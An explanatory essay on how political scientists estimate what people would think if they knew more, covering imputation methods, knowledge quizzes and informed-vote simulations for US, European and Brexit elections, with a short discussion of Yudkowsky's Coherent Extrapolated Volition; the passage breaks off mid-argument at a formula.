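# How added information changes people's political and moral views

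## What does it mean to ask what people would think if they knew more?

Opinion surveys record what people think about a policy given what they currently know. Some researchers, mostly in political science, try to estimate what the same people would think if they knew more. They have to estimate this counterfactual indirectly, because nobody can observe one person at one moment both with and without a piece of knowledge.

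Suppose a voter wants the government to spend more on prisons and believes that crime has been rising for years, when it has actually been falling. If her view rests on the trend, she would probably drop it on learning the truth. But she might conclude that prisons caused the fall and hold her view more firmly, or she might want offenders locked up whatever the trend. An outsider cannot tell which from the crime figures alone. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, Gilens (2001) found that ignorance of facts such as the direction of the crime rate and the amount of the US federal budget that goes to foreign aid leads many Americans to hold political views they would not otherwise hold.

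A voter's *informed preference* is the opinion she would hold if she had more, or all, of the relevant knowledge. Some writers call it an enlightened preference. The *information effect* is the difference between the opinion she reports and the informed preference that researchers estimate for her. Both terms also apply to whole populations.

Barabas, Jerit and colleagues (2014) define knowledge as "the range of factual information about politics that is stored in long ..." a definition they take from the political scientists Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter. They separate general facts from policy-specific ones. *General political knowledge* covers political figures, parties and institutions, and researchers usually measure it with a short survey quiz. *Policy-specific knowledge* covers facts that bear on one policy, such as whether crime is falling, and a person who does well on the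 quiz can still get these facts wrong.

Change in a group's opinions can also be measured in two ways. Suppose 100 people are split evenly on a policy. After they learn something, 20 move from favour to oppose and 20 move the other way. The split is still 50–50, so the *net change* is zero, but the *gross change* is 40 because 40 people changed their answer. If *a* people in 100 move one way and *b* move the other, gross change is *a* + *b* and net change is the difference between *a* and *b*. Gross change is therefore never smaller than net change, and it can be much larger. Net change is the useful figure for predicting a referendum, but someone who wants to act on behalf of a particular person needs to know how likely that person is to be among the 40.

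### How much people know

Delli Carpini and Keeter collected more than 2,000 factual questions about politics from some 50 years of American surveys for a book they published in 1996. Delli Carpini (2005), in *An Overview of the State of Citizens' Knowledge About Politics*, reports that more than half of respondents answered correctly on only 4 in 10 of these questions. On 1 question in 4, fewer than a quarter did. A national sample averaged about 50 per cent on a 50-question quiz, which he takes to mean that the public is poorly informed but not uninformed. What people do know can be of little use for judging policy. In 1992, 86 per cent of likely voters knew that President Bush's dog was called Millie, and 15 per cent knew that both main presidential candidates favoured the death penalty.

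Political knowledge also varies widely around the average. Althaus (2003), in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, scored respondents to a large academic survey from the 1992 election on 18 questions about parties, candidates and institutions. The best-informed quarter averaged 15.6 right answers, and the worst-informed quarter averaged 2.5.

Recent figures look much the same. *A Third of Americans Cannot Name the Three Branches of Government* (Rozansky, 2026) reports that 65 per cent of 1,034 US adults surveyed in August 2026 could name the executive, legislative and judicial branches. The figure was 70 per cent in 2025 and 65 per cent in 2024, and neither difference is statistically significant. Nine per cent could name all five rights that the First Amendment protects, and 24 per cent could name none. These numbers are all American, and Delli Carpini thinks Americans know slightly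 less about politics than people in comparable countries, though he calls the comparative evidence sparse.

### Two reasons to think ignorance does little harm

Low quiz scores would not matter much if people reached their informed preferences anyway. There are two arguments that they do, or that the public as a whole does.

One argument is that shortcuts, which political scientists call heuristics, can stand in for detailed knowledge. A voter who has never read a health bill can judge it by whether her party, her union or a politician she distrusts supports it. If the cue is good, she reaches the opinion that long study would have given her, and her information effect is zero however badly she does on a quiz. A related idea from psychology is that people may adjust a running judgement as facts reach them and then forget the facts. A quiz would then measure their recall and miss knowledge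 they have already used.

Althaus reviewed the evidence for this in 2003 and thought it modest. Most of it came from experiments on a handful of issues at particular times. He found little to show that large numbers of people use shortcuts effectively across many issues, and even less to show that the shortcuts lead them to the opinions they would give if they were better informed. Delli Carpini adds that a shortcut takes some knowledge to use, since the voter has to know enough to connect the cue with her own interests. The 1992 survey gives a rough idea of how often people have that much. A party cue about the size of government helps most if one knows which party wants more government services. In Althaus's figures 54 per cent of all respondents could place the two parties correctly on this, and 15 per cent of the worst-informed quarter could. (People can follow a party without being able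 to place it on a survey scale, so the figures weaken the argument without refuting it.)

The other argument concedes that individuals get things wrong and holds that their mistakes cancel. Its best-known statement is *The Rational Public* (1992) by Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro. As Althaus quotes them, collective opinion is "stable (though not immovable), meaningful, and indeed rational" even where individual opinions are erratic. The reasoning is statistical. Write each person's reported opinion on a numerical scale as

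$$x_i = v_i + e_i$$

where $v_i$ is the informed preference and $e_i$ the error that comes from not knowing enough. The average report is then the average informed preference plus the average error. If the errors centre on zero and one person's error has no connection with another's, the average error shrinks as the group grows, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of its size. A thousand people who are each typically off by 2 points on a 7-point scale give an average that is typically off by about 0.06.

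*Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) reaches a similar result in a formal model where it takes people effort to learn what an option is worth to them. When the errors in their reports are uncorrelated, the average report converges on the population's true average. But the paper also proves that no mechanism can give equally good guarantees for some other quantities, such as how many people would buy a product at a fixed price. A survey percentage looks more like these quantities than like an average, since it counts the people whose support exceeds some threshold.

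Random errors can cancel out enough to leave the majority on the right side but still distort the percentages. If 30 people in 100 understand a proposal, with 20 in favour and 10 against, and the other 70 answer at random, splitting 35 each way, a survey will show 55 in favour and 45 against. But if the other 70 would have divided as the informed 30 did had they understood the proposal, true support is 67 per cent, and the survey shows a margin of 10 points instead of about 33.

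An older version of the argument applies to questions with a right answer. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 that if each voter independently has a better than even chance of being right, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. If each voter has a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time with 101 voters and more than 99.9 per cent of the time with 1,001.

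### When errors do not cancel

All of this assumes that people's errors are random and so tend to cancel out. But people who do not know the crime trend are unlikely to guess at random; if the news they see is full of crimes, most will guess that crime is rising. In the earlier example, if a shared false belief leads 42 of the 70 people who did not understand the proposal to oppose it and 28 to favour it, adding the informed 30 gives 48 in favour and 52 against, which reverses the majority. A bigger sample does not help, because everyone's error has the same cause.

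Condorcet's result reverses under the same condition. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) lists among the theorem's limitations that the majority picks the wrong alternative when voters lean towards it. If each of the 1,001 voters has a 45 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right less than once in a thousand votes. The paper also describes a crowd with a strong prior belief in the wrong answer, in which only a minority has the specialised knowledge to correct it.

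A survey can mislead even when random errors cancel out, if some kinds of people know more than others. Imagine 100 well-off people, of whom 80 understand a jobs programme, and 100 poor people, of whom 20 do. Among those who understand it, 25 per cent of the well-off and 85 per cent of the poor are in favour. If everyone understood it, 110 of the 200 would be in favour, or 55 per cent. In the actual survey, the 100 people who don't understand it guess, and 50 of them say they are in favour. Adding the 20 informed well-off people and 17 informed poor people in favour gives 87 out of 200, or 43.5 per cent. The guesses cancelled out as expected, so the informed determined which side had the majority, and most of them were well-off.

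These numbers are invented, but a 1989 survey that Delli Carpini describes found the same pattern. Three quarters of black Americans scored below three quarters of white Americans on political knowledge. Well over three quarters of people with family incomes under $20,000 scored below the median for those with more than $50,000. Men outscored women, and older people outscored younger ones. Delli Carpini therefore says the cancelling argument holds only if all citizens can work out and express their interests, or if those who can are representative of the rest. Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, concluded that low and uneven knowledge often causes opinion surveys to misrepresent the mix of voices in a society.

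How far errors lean, and whose opinions the informed minority supplies, will differ from issue to issue, and theory cannot fill in the amounts. Researchers have three main ways of estimating them:

- In *statistical imputation*, they estimate a person's informed preference from the answers of well-informed people with the same social characteristics.
- In an *information experiment*, they give a fact or an argument to randomly chosen people and compare their views with those of a control group.
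- In a *deliberative poll*, they survey a random sample before and after balanced briefing, moderated small-group discussion and questions to experts.

### Who needs the answer

Some political theorists need an answer to this question because they define a person's interests as what she would prefer if she were informed. Althaus (2003), in *The Impact of Information Effects*, a chapter of the same book, describes older views of interests. Marx and Burke thought a group's interests were objective, so an observer could identify them whatever its members said they wanted. For Rousseau, and on some accounts the early utilitarians, interests were inseparable from the wishes people express. Both views have awkward consequences, since the first lets an observer overrule everyone and the second implies that nobody can be mistaken about what is good for them. Defining interests as informed preferences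 is a middle position, because the preferences are still the person's own but no longer reflect her factual mistakes.

Althaus quotes the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, who in 1983 described interests as "the preferences that people would have if their information were perfect." Her definition includes what people would know in retrospect if they could live out the consequences of each choice before making it. A briefing paper can tell someone what a divorce law provides, but it can't give her the experience of living under that law for ten years. On Mansbridge's view, then, the results of all three methods are estimates of a smaller change than her definition calls for.

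*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), makes a more ambitious use of the idea. It proposes that a very powerful AI should act on what humankind would want under better conditions, one of them being that we "knew more". In Yudkowsky's example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but in a sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this second want Fred's volition.

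Fred's case is easier than that of the voter and the prisons because he has one aim and one fact connects it to one choice, so anybody can predict what he would do if he knew that fact. Yudkowsky knew that most cases are harder, and he used three terms to describe them. *Distance* is how difficult it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolation becomes. *Coherence* is strong agreement between the extrapolated wishes of many people, without strong disagreement. The AI was to act only where it found coherence, and it was to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Evidence on real people who learn more bears on all three. Large changes in their views suggest distance, changes in no predictable direction suggest spread, and a public that divides further as it learns would give the AI less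 agreement to act on.

But knowledge is only one of Yudkowsky's conditions. The others are that we thought faster, were more the people we wished we were, and had grown up farther together. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, his later statement of the idea, describes people who know everything the AI knows, think as fast as it does, consider all the arguments, and have perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. A case in the 2004 essay shows why knowledge alone may not be enough. Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition by extrapolating what Fred would want if the hatred were weaker, and accurate information about Steve might not weaken it. Discussion in a deliberative poll may come a little closer to the condition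 about growing up together. None of the three methods tests what people would want if they were more the people they wish they were.

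## How is a fully informed opinion calculated from an ordinary survey?

Statistical imputation can be done without an experiment, using a survey that asked each person for their opinions, their social characteristics and the answers to a few factual questions. The estimated information effect is the difference in opinion between people who share the same characteristics but know different amounts.

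The method comes from three works from the 1990s. In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), Bartels applied it to six US presidential elections. Delli Carpini and Keeter applied it to policy opinions in their 1996 book, and Althaus applied it to policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey.

### The equation

Althaus's version is the simplest to write down. Suppose the survey asks whether people favour a policy. A logistic regression, or logit, estimates each respondent's probability of saying yes:

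$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}=\alpha+\beta K_i+\sum_j\gamma_j D_{ij}+\sum_j\delta_j K_i D_{ij}$$

- $p_i$ is the probability that person $i$ favours the policy. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. A 60 per cent chance means odds of 1.5 to 1, and the logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.41. Working in log-odds keeps every estimated probability between 0 and 1.
- $K_i$ is the person's score on a knowledge quiz.
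- $D_{ij}$ is the person's value on social characteristic $j$, such as 1 for a woman and 0 for a man.
- $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma_j$ and $\delta_j$ are the coefficients that best fit the answers. $\alpha$ sets the baseline and $\beta$ is the effect of knowledge on someone whose characteristics are all coded zero. $\gamma_j$ is the difference that characteristic $j$ makes among people who score zero on the quiz, and $\delta_j$ is the amount by which it alters the effect of knowledge.

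The terms in the last sum, which multiply knowledge by each characteristic, are called interactions. One more point on the quiz changes person $i$'s log-odds by $\beta+\sum_j\delta_j D_{ij}$, which can be positive for one kind of person and negative for another. In the invented example of the jobs programme, people who did not understand the programme split evenly, while among those who understood it, 25 per cent of the well-off and 85 per cent of the poor were in favour. If understanding and being poor are each coded as 1, $\beta$ is −1.10 and $\delta$ is +2.83, so understanding lowers the log-odds by 1.10 for the well-off and raises them by 1.73 for the poor. Without the interaction, the model would have a single knowledge coefficient, and understanding would have to shift rich and poor in the same direction. Bartels used interactions because information might push some kinds of voters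 towards the Republicans and others towards the Democrats.

The two arguments that ignorance does little harm can be stated as predictions about this equation. If shortcuts work perfectly, people with the same characteristics hold the same opinions whatever their quiz scores, so $\beta$ and every $\delta_j$ are zero. If shortcuts fail but errors cancel, the coefficients are not all zero, but the average opinion of the whole public is the same as it would be if everyone were fully informed. Bartels set up his hypotheses in that order.

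### Four steps

Althaus's calculation then runs as follows:

1. Fit the equation to people's actual answers, quiz scores and characteristics.
2. Change everyone's quiz score to the maximum and leave their other characteristics alone.
3. Recompute each person's probability of favouring the policy, using the coefficients from step 1.
4. Average the new probabilities over the whole sample and compare the result with the percentage in the survey.

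In symbols, with $K_{\max}$ for a perfect score and $N$ for the number of people,

$$p_i^*=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(\alpha+\beta K_{\max}+\sum_j(\gamma_j+\delta_j K_{\max})D_{ij}\right)}},\qquad P^*=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i^*$$

$P^*$ is the imputed level of support. When a logit is fitted in this way, averaging its probabilities at people's real quiz scores gives exactly the percentage in favour among those who gave an opinion. For them, the whole information effect therefore comes from step 2.

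The calculation gives each person a probability of favouring the policy, not a new opinion. If a woman's probability falls from 0.70 to 0.45, an estimated 70 in 100 people like her favour the policy now, and 45 in 100 would if they all had perfect scores. This is a net change. Some people might switch towards the policy while others switch against it, so the calculation can't show how many would switch in total, or whether she would be one of them.

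### A worked example

Two groups, A and B, are equal in size. Members of B are three times as likely to be well informed.

| Group | Share well informed | Support among the well informed | Support among the rest | Support in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 65% | 60% |
| B | 60% | 55% | 60% | 57% |

The ordinary survey result is the average of the last column, 58.5 per cent in favour. Imputation assigns everyone in A the 40 per cent support found among A's well-informed members, and everyone in B the 55 per cent found among B's. The average is then 47.5 per cent, so a majority in favour becomes a majority against. The information effect is the difference between the two averages, 11 points, with 10 from A and 1 from B.

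One possible shortcut is to poll only the well informed. If groups A and B each have 100 people, that means polling 20 people from A, of whom 8 are in favour, and 60 from B, of whom 33 are in favour. In total, 41 of the 80 people polled, or about 51 per cent, are in favour.

The ordinary survey shows the most support for the policy because 120 of its 200 respondents are not well informed, and they favour it more than the others do. Polling only the well informed removes their answers but also removes most of group A, so B counts three times as much as A. Imputation uses the same informed answers but gives each group its proper weight of one half. The philosopher Ahlstrom-Vij, who proposes deciding elections by imputed votes in *The Case for Modelled Democracy* (2022), stresses that the model estimates the effect of knowledge within each social profile rather than assigning everyone the opinions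 of the best informed.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. If the survey had 1,000 respondents, the figure of 40 per cent for group A would come from only 100 of them. The usual 95 per cent margin of error would be about 3 points either way for the survey result and about 5.6 for the imputed one. The smaller the share of well-informed people in a group, the more its imputed opinion depends on a few respondents, and the method makes its largest corrections for these groups.

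Althaus also fills in an opinion for people who answered "don't know", using the equation to calculate a probability from their characteristics, as for everyone else. Leaving them out would bring back part of the bias because, as Delli Carpini reports, less informed citizens are less likely to have opinions on current issues. Suppose half of the uninformed members of A had said "don't know". Group A would then supply only 60 of the 160 answers, and an imputation restricted to those who answered would give 49.4 per cent. Including the other 40 people brings the result back to 47.5 per cent.

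### A real case

One policy Althaus examined was a law requiring a wife to notify her husband before an abortion. In the survey, 65.5 per cent of respondents favoured it. With everyone's knowledge set to the maximum, support fell to about 51 per cent.

Women's support fell by 20 points and men's by 8. The model can estimate a different change for each sex because it includes an interaction between knowledge and sex. If men and women had started with equal support, full information would have left them 12 points apart, so the ordinary survey may have hidden a disagreement between the sexes as well as overstating support. There is a separate dispute over whether knowledge itself changed women's views, or whether women who do well on political quizzes also differ from other women in other ways.

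### What the quiz asks

To develop the quiz described in *Measuring Political Knowledge*, Delli Carpini and Keeter (1993) asked 111 political scientists what an average citizen ought to know. Of eight topics, a majority considered only the institutions and processes of government essential. In the spring of 1989, they asked 610 American adults 42 factual questions by telephone, then dropped three that performed very badly. The rest ranged from the length of a president's term, which 96 per cent knew, to the date of women's suffrage, which 10 per cent knew. They then looked for the questions that best separated high overall scorers from low scorers.

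After a further test on the national election surveys of 1990 and 1991 they recommended five questions for general use:

- What job does the current vice president (whom the interviewer names) hold?
- Who decides whether a law is constitutional?
- How large a majority do the Senate and House need to override a presidential veto?
- Which party had the most members in the House of Representatives before the last election?
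- Which party is more conservative?

In those surveys, 84 per cent of respondents could identify the vice president and 37 per cent knew the majority needed to override a veto. Interviewers were instructed to say beforehand that many people don't know the answers. Some testing specialists recommend instead telling everyone to guess, so that people who are more willing to guess gain no advantage. Delli Carpini and Keeter thought lucky guesses were the more serious problem, especially on questions with only two possible answers.

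Five questions can stand in for many because people tend to be generalists. Someone who knows about the parties usually knows about the institutions too. In the 1989 data, five questions accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in scores on all 39. Delli Carpini and Keeter also invited 21 people who had taken a four-question quiz to two-hour discussions and counted the facts they used. Quiz scores correlated at 0.51 with the use of facts and predicted it better than education or interest in politics did, though the sample was small. Delli Carpini and Keeter accept that general knowledge may be only weakly related to expertise in a narrow field. A person who knows the Social Security rules by heart but ignores the rest of politics gets a low $K$, even when the survey question is about Social Security.

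The political scientist Arthur Lupia asks what good it does a citizen to know something like the name of the Chief Justice. Ahlstrom-Vij (2023), in *Political Knowledge*, answers by comparing the quiz to medical diagnosis. A question is useful if informed people usually get it right and uninformed people usually don't, even when nobody needs the fact to vote well. This is a fair defence of using the quiz to rank people, but it changes the meaning of step 2. Raising a respondent's $K$ to the maximum assigns her the opinions that go with everything high scorers know, not just with the five or twenty facts on the quiz, and nobody has a list of what that knowledge includes.

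"Fully informed" therefore means getting a perfect score. As Ahlstrom-Vij says, it doesn't mean omniscience. The standard is still demanding, since even the best-informed quarter of Althaus's 1992 respondents averaged less than a perfect score.

### What stays the same about a person

Step 2 changes only a person's knowledge, so the researcher has to decide which other characteristics to hold constant. In the book, Althaus chose education, income, age, party, race, gender, marital status, occupation, religion, union membership, home ownership, parenthood, financial situation, region and type of community.

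Ahlstrom-Vij defends a list of this kind as a compromise. If the model held nothing constant, everyone would get the same adjustment, and we would learn little about any particular person. If it held people's attitudes constant, it would rule out information effects from the start, because those attitudes are what knowledge might change. He would also leave out authoritarian dispositions, although they predict political opinions well, because being informed may affect whether people develop them. He keeps party because it reflects a person's broader values. That choice is harder to justify than he allows, because some people might leave their party if they knew more, and a model that holds party constant cannot count the effects of their leaving.

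People also know things that no quiz asks about, such as what it is like to go hungry. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that holding income, race and similar characteristics constant preserves most of this knowledge. Each simulated respondent then keeps her own experience and gains a high scorer's knowledge, but does not gain anyone else's experience.

His example is the 2016 referendum on Britain's membership of the European Union. He used a 2017 survey of 2,194 people with six knowledge questions, in which 49.4 per cent supported remaining. Imputation raised that figure to 54.5 per cent. This calculation assumes that every fully informed person votes. When he dropped that assumption by adding abstention as a third possible answer and estimating all three probabilities together, the effect went in the same direction.

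### How the three founding versions differ

Bartels studied votes for the two main parties' presidential candidates, and he used no quiz. After each interview in the national election surveys, the interviewer rates how well informed the respondent seemed on a five-point scale. Bartels converted the five ratings into scores of 0.95, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05. He then estimated two sets of coefficients, one for a fully informed voter and one for a wholly uninformed voter, and placed each real voter between them. With $I_i$ for the score, and a constant included among the characteristics, the model is

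$$\Phi^{-1}(p_i)=I_i\sum_j b_j^{F}D_{ij}+(1-I_i)\sum_j b_j^{U}D_{ij}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of voting for one of the two candidates, and $b^F$ and $b^U$ are the informed and uninformed coefficients. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, which makes this a probit model, and it plays the same role as the log-odds. For a voter with an information score of 0.8, the model gives the informed coefficients a weight of 0.8 and the uninformed ones a weight of 0.2. Multiplying out the brackets gives main effects and interactions, so the structure is the same as Althaus's. Bartels's fully informed voter has a score of 1, but nobody in the data scores above 0.95.

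Delli Carpini and Keeter found that an interviewer's impression is a better basis for $K$ than it sounds, since it correlated at 0.62 with their five questions and 0.68 with a 17-question quiz. They add that hearing the respondent answer knowledge questions just beforehand must have helped the interviewers, who were also well trained and conducted long interviews face to face. They would trust ratings from short telephone surveys less.

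In their 1996 book, Delli Carpini and Keeter used quiz scores and focused mainly on how informed and uninformed members of the same social group differ. According to Delli Carpini's summary of some of the results, informed women were more supportive of programmes to protect women's rights than less informed women, and informed people on low incomes were more supportive of programmes to provide jobs. On some questions, better-informed members of advantaged groups, such as whites, were also more supportive of policies that help minorities. Althaus used much the same procedure but focused on the public as a whole and on how much the percentages in opinion surveys would change.

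Researchers also disagree about what the imputed opinion represents. Bartels dismissed non-empirical attempts to work out a group's interests, and treated uninformed votes simply as prone to error and bias. Delli Carpini and Keeter, like Althaus, argued that better-informed people understand their own interests better. In their view, an imputed opinion is evidence of what is good for a person as well as of what she would say if fully informed.

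## How far, and in which direction, do calculated informed opinions differ from actual ones?

In his 1998 article, Althaus estimated how respondents to the American surveys of 1988 and 1992 would have answered 45 policy questions if they had been fully informed. The estimated percentages differed from the actual ones by about 7 points on average. The difference was 5 points or less on 20 questions, 6 to 10 points on 13 questions, 11 to 15 points on nine, and more than 15 points on three.

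Sampling error probably accounts for some of the average shift. The average ignores the direction of each shift, so chance errors in opposite directions don't cancel. If full information had no effect and the chance errors had a standard deviation of 3 points, the average shift would still be about 2.4 points. With errors of that size, many of the 20 smallest shifts could be noise, but a shift of 15 points almost certainly isn't.

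On 9 of the 45 questions, full information changed which answer came out ahead. For example, willingness to pay more tax to cut the budget deficit rose from 31 to 53 per cent. Support for letting gay couples adopt children also rose, from 28 to 40 per cent, but remained a minority view. The share of people who wanted the government to do more fell from 65 to 50 per cent, turning a clear majority into a tie, much as happened on the husband-notification law.

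Neither American party would have liked all of these results. Republicans could welcome the fall in demand for government and the slight fall in support for affirmative action, but not the greater support for taxes and gay adoption. Democrats would have objected to the first two changes instead.

### What Althaus's book adds

Althaus's 2003 book covers more questions and puts the average collective shift at 6.5 points, close to the earlier figure. It also gives the average change in an individual's probability of favouring a policy, ignoring direction, which Ahlstrom-Vij reports as 12.8 points.

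If everyone moved the same way, the two averages would be equal. Let $u$ be the average movement in the direction that prevails on each question and $d$ the average movement against it. Then

$$u+d=12.8,\qquad u-d=6.5$$

so $u$ is about 9.7 and $d$ about 3.2. Roughly three quarters of the movement goes one way, and a quarter goes the other way and cancels part of it. The errors that come from ignorance therefore do cancel to some extent, but about half of their total size survives in the collective result.

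The individual average is also the minimum share of people who would switch, because gross change is never smaller than net change. Althaus's estimates imply that full information would change at least 13 in 100 answers on a typical question.

Individual shifts are similar in size across topics. They average 15.7 points on taxes and spending, 14.1 on welfare, 13.9 on the environment, 13.8 on health care, 12.3 on gay rights and 12.1 on equality. Even on abortion, where people might be expected to have firm views, the average is 14.6. Shifts vary more predictably between social groups, with high-school dropouts, poor people and people in rural areas moving further than graduates, affluent people, and people in cities and suburbs. This partly results from the method, because people with low quiz scores have further to go to reach the maximum.

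Large shifts were again common enough to change some majority opinions. On questions about governance, correcting for information changed the collective preference nearly half the time.

Althaus found the informed public more willing to be involved abroad but less willing to use force. It was less conservative on social questions, the environment and equal rights, and more conservative on morality and the proper limits of government. The label "morality" can mislead, since many people would call abortion and gay adoption moral questions, and in the examples above the informed public was less conservative on both.

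### Presidential votes and economic beliefs

Votes move less than policy opinions. In the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992, Bartels found that Democrats did almost 2 percentage points better on average than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and that incumbents did almost 5 points better. He had expected ignorance to help incumbents, since people hesitate to support a candidate they know little about. Individual voters' probabilities of supporting a candidate moved by about 10 points on average, so here too, much of the movement cancelled out across voters.

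The calculated informed votes did not change the winner of any of the six elections, but these elections were a poor test of whether a bias toward incumbents can decide a result. Three of the five incumbents lost, in 1976, 1980 and 1992. Nixon in 1972 and Reagan in 1984 won by about 23 and 18 points, and moving 5 points from each to his opponent would have narrowed those margins by only 10. The 1988 election had no incumbent and went to the Republican, and Bartels's average for the parties suggests that full information would have helped him. A 5-point bias could easily decide a close race in which the incumbent was slightly ahead.

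Votes may also change less than opinions. A voter who learns more may come to want both less government and more rights for gay couples. The first change makes the Republicans more attractive to her and the second makes the Democrats more attractive, so she may well vote as before. Ahlstrom-Vij points out that a two-party system can hide such changes, which might still matter inside each party when it picks a candidate or writes a platform. Nearly all these simulations keep the parties and candidates as they were, although the parties would probably have offered different candidates and platforms if voters had been better informed for twenty years.

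The economist Bryan Caplan applied a version of the method to beliefs about the economy in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007). He used a 1996 survey in which ordinary Americans and economists with doctorates answered the same questions. He then estimated what the public would believe if people had the economists' training but kept their own incomes, politics and other characteristics. The estimated beliefs were more favourable to markets and foreign trade than the public's actual beliefs, and less gloomy about how the economy was doing.

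Caplan's results point the same way as Althaus's on the role of government. But Caplan uses a doctorate in economics as the standard of knowledge, while Althaus uses a perfect score on a civics quiz. If economists share a mistake, or a taste for markets that led them into economics, Caplan's calculation includes it in everyone's estimated informed opinion. People can also change their beliefs without changing what they want. Someone can accept that imports make the country richer and still want a tariff because a factory in her town would close without one.

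### Elections in other countries

Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen (2023), in *As We Like It*, compare results from several countries and suggest that an effect of more than about 3 points on an election is substantial. By that standard, the typical effect is borderline.

In *Information, visibility and elections*, Blais and colleagues (2009) found an information effect in three of six Canadian elections. Each time, voters' lack of information helped the Liberal Party. The effect averaged 2.3 points across parties, and one of the six elections would probably have had a different outcome if voters had been better informed.

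*A Matter of Fact?* (Oscarsson 2007) simulated the six Swedish general elections from 1985 to 2002 with fully informed voters. The parties of the right had an average net gain of 2.7 points, and the outcome would probably have changed in two of the six elections. The average is about the same size as in Canada and smaller than Bartels's figure for incumbents, but a small shift can matter more in Sweden because its governments depend on narrow margins between two blocs of parties.

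Kasper Hansen, who studied two Danish elections, argues that knowledge should have larger effects where there are more parties, because it can push voters towards several of them. In his simulations, the coalition that actually took office would still have done so in both elections, but the balance between parties within each bloc changed a good deal. For one election, doubling voters' knowledge in the simulation almost doubled support for the Conservatives. Yosef Bhatti found an average effect of 3.5 points in European Parliament elections in Denmark, Finland and Sweden, with some parties gaining or losing more than 10.

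More knowledge can change vote shares by altering what people want or by showing them that another party is closer to what they already wanted. *The effect of information on voting behavior* isolates the second effect, using Swedish surveys that asked both voters and politicians about their preferences. Uninformed voters were significantly worse at voting for the politicians they agreed with most, and their mistakes did not cancel out. If voters had been fully informed but kept the same policy views, the ruling majority would have been different in almost 5 per cent of municipalities, or about 14 of Sweden's 290. A change in votes therefore does not reliably show how far people's underlying preferences would move.

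### The Brexit referendum

Among these studies, the largest effect on a national vote was for Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, though its size depends heavily on the model. In Ahlstrom-Vij's main model, informed support for Remain was 5.1 points higher than actual support. The gap grew to 6.3 points when he stopped holding party and union membership constant, and shrank to 2.5 when he held them constant and added a measure of authoritarian attitudes.

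Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen reanalysed the same survey using a more elaborate method. They counted people as fully informed if they answered all six knowledge questions correctly, which 26 per cent did. They then gave extra weight to informed people from groups in which few are informed, such as those with little education, and to uninformed people from groups in which most are informed. This was meant to make informed and uninformed people alike in everything except knowledge, as if knowledge had been assigned at random. In their calculation, support for Leave fell from 51.9 to 42.2 per cent if party stayed constant, and to 41.3 per cent if it did not.

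These shifts of 9.7 and 10.6 points are far larger than Ahlstrom-Vij's earlier 5.1 and 6.3. Of the increase, 1.3 points come from measuring the later shifts from the referendum result of 48.1 per cent for Remain, rather than the survey's 49.4 per cent. The other 3 points or so come from changes to the model and the weighting. The people and their quiz answers were the same, so a reasonable change of method can change the estimate by nearly as much as the whole information effect in a typical election.

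The survey also took place between June and October 2017, about a year after the vote. Some respondents may have learned about politics by following the aftermath, so their knowledge when surveyed may differ from what they knew when they voted.

In *Are Brexit Supporters Ignorant?*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, Bromund (2019) objects that a study found no consistent difference in overall knowledge between Leave and Remain voters. That finding is compatible with an informed electorate voting differently, because older people tend to know more about politics and were also more likely to vote Leave. *Why information matters in politics*, a guide to the method, uses a British panel survey as its example. In that survey, people over 65 scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher on political knowledge than people aged 18 to 25 with similar education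 and income.

Some invented numbers show how this works:

| Group | Informed people | Leave voters among them | Uninformed people | Leave voters among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 older voters | 60 | 33 (55%) | 40 | 30 (75%) |
| 100 younger voters | 20 | 4 (20%) | 80 | 28 (35%) |

Leave gets 95 of the 200 votes. Of the Leave voters, 37 (39 per cent) are informed, compared with 43 of the 105 Remain voters (41 per cent), so the two sides are about equally informed. Yet within each age group, informed people are less likely to vote Leave. Giving everyone the opinions of informed people their own age cuts the Leave vote from 47.5 to 37.5 per cent.

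The effect may have been so much larger than in ordinary elections partly because a referendum is about a single issue. In a general election, as in the American case, learning about one issue can move a voter towards a party while learning about another moves her away from it.

### The United States since 2004

Calculations from more recent American election surveys show smaller effects on some questions. In *Do We Live in a “Post-Truth” Era?*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2021) used the national election surveys from 2004, 2008, 2012 and 2016 to study six preferences: a Republican president, less government, more immigration, stricter gun laws, the death penalty, and adoption by same-sex couples. He counted respondents as informed if their scores were in the top quarter across the four surveys, because only 12 per cent had the highest score.

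With an informed electorate, support for a Republican president would have been about 0.2 points higher in 2004, 2.5 higher in 2008, 0.5 higher in 2012 and 0.1 lower in 2016. Only the 2008 difference is large enough to be interesting, and he advises caution because it is barely statistically significant. On immigration, gun laws and same-sex adoption, the information effects shrank between 2004 and 2016.

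Ahlstrom-Vij takes this as evidence for a "post-truth" era, in which people rely more on what their own side thinks and less on the substance of policy. If facts play little part in forming a preference, learning more of them will not change it. He considers whether people had instead started to use facts more, but argues that this should have made the effects grow, since most people still had plenty to learn.

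There is a simpler explanation for part of the decline. If a share $s$ of the public is already informed, and becoming informed would move the rest by an average of $m$ points, the information effect is

$$(1-s)\,m$$

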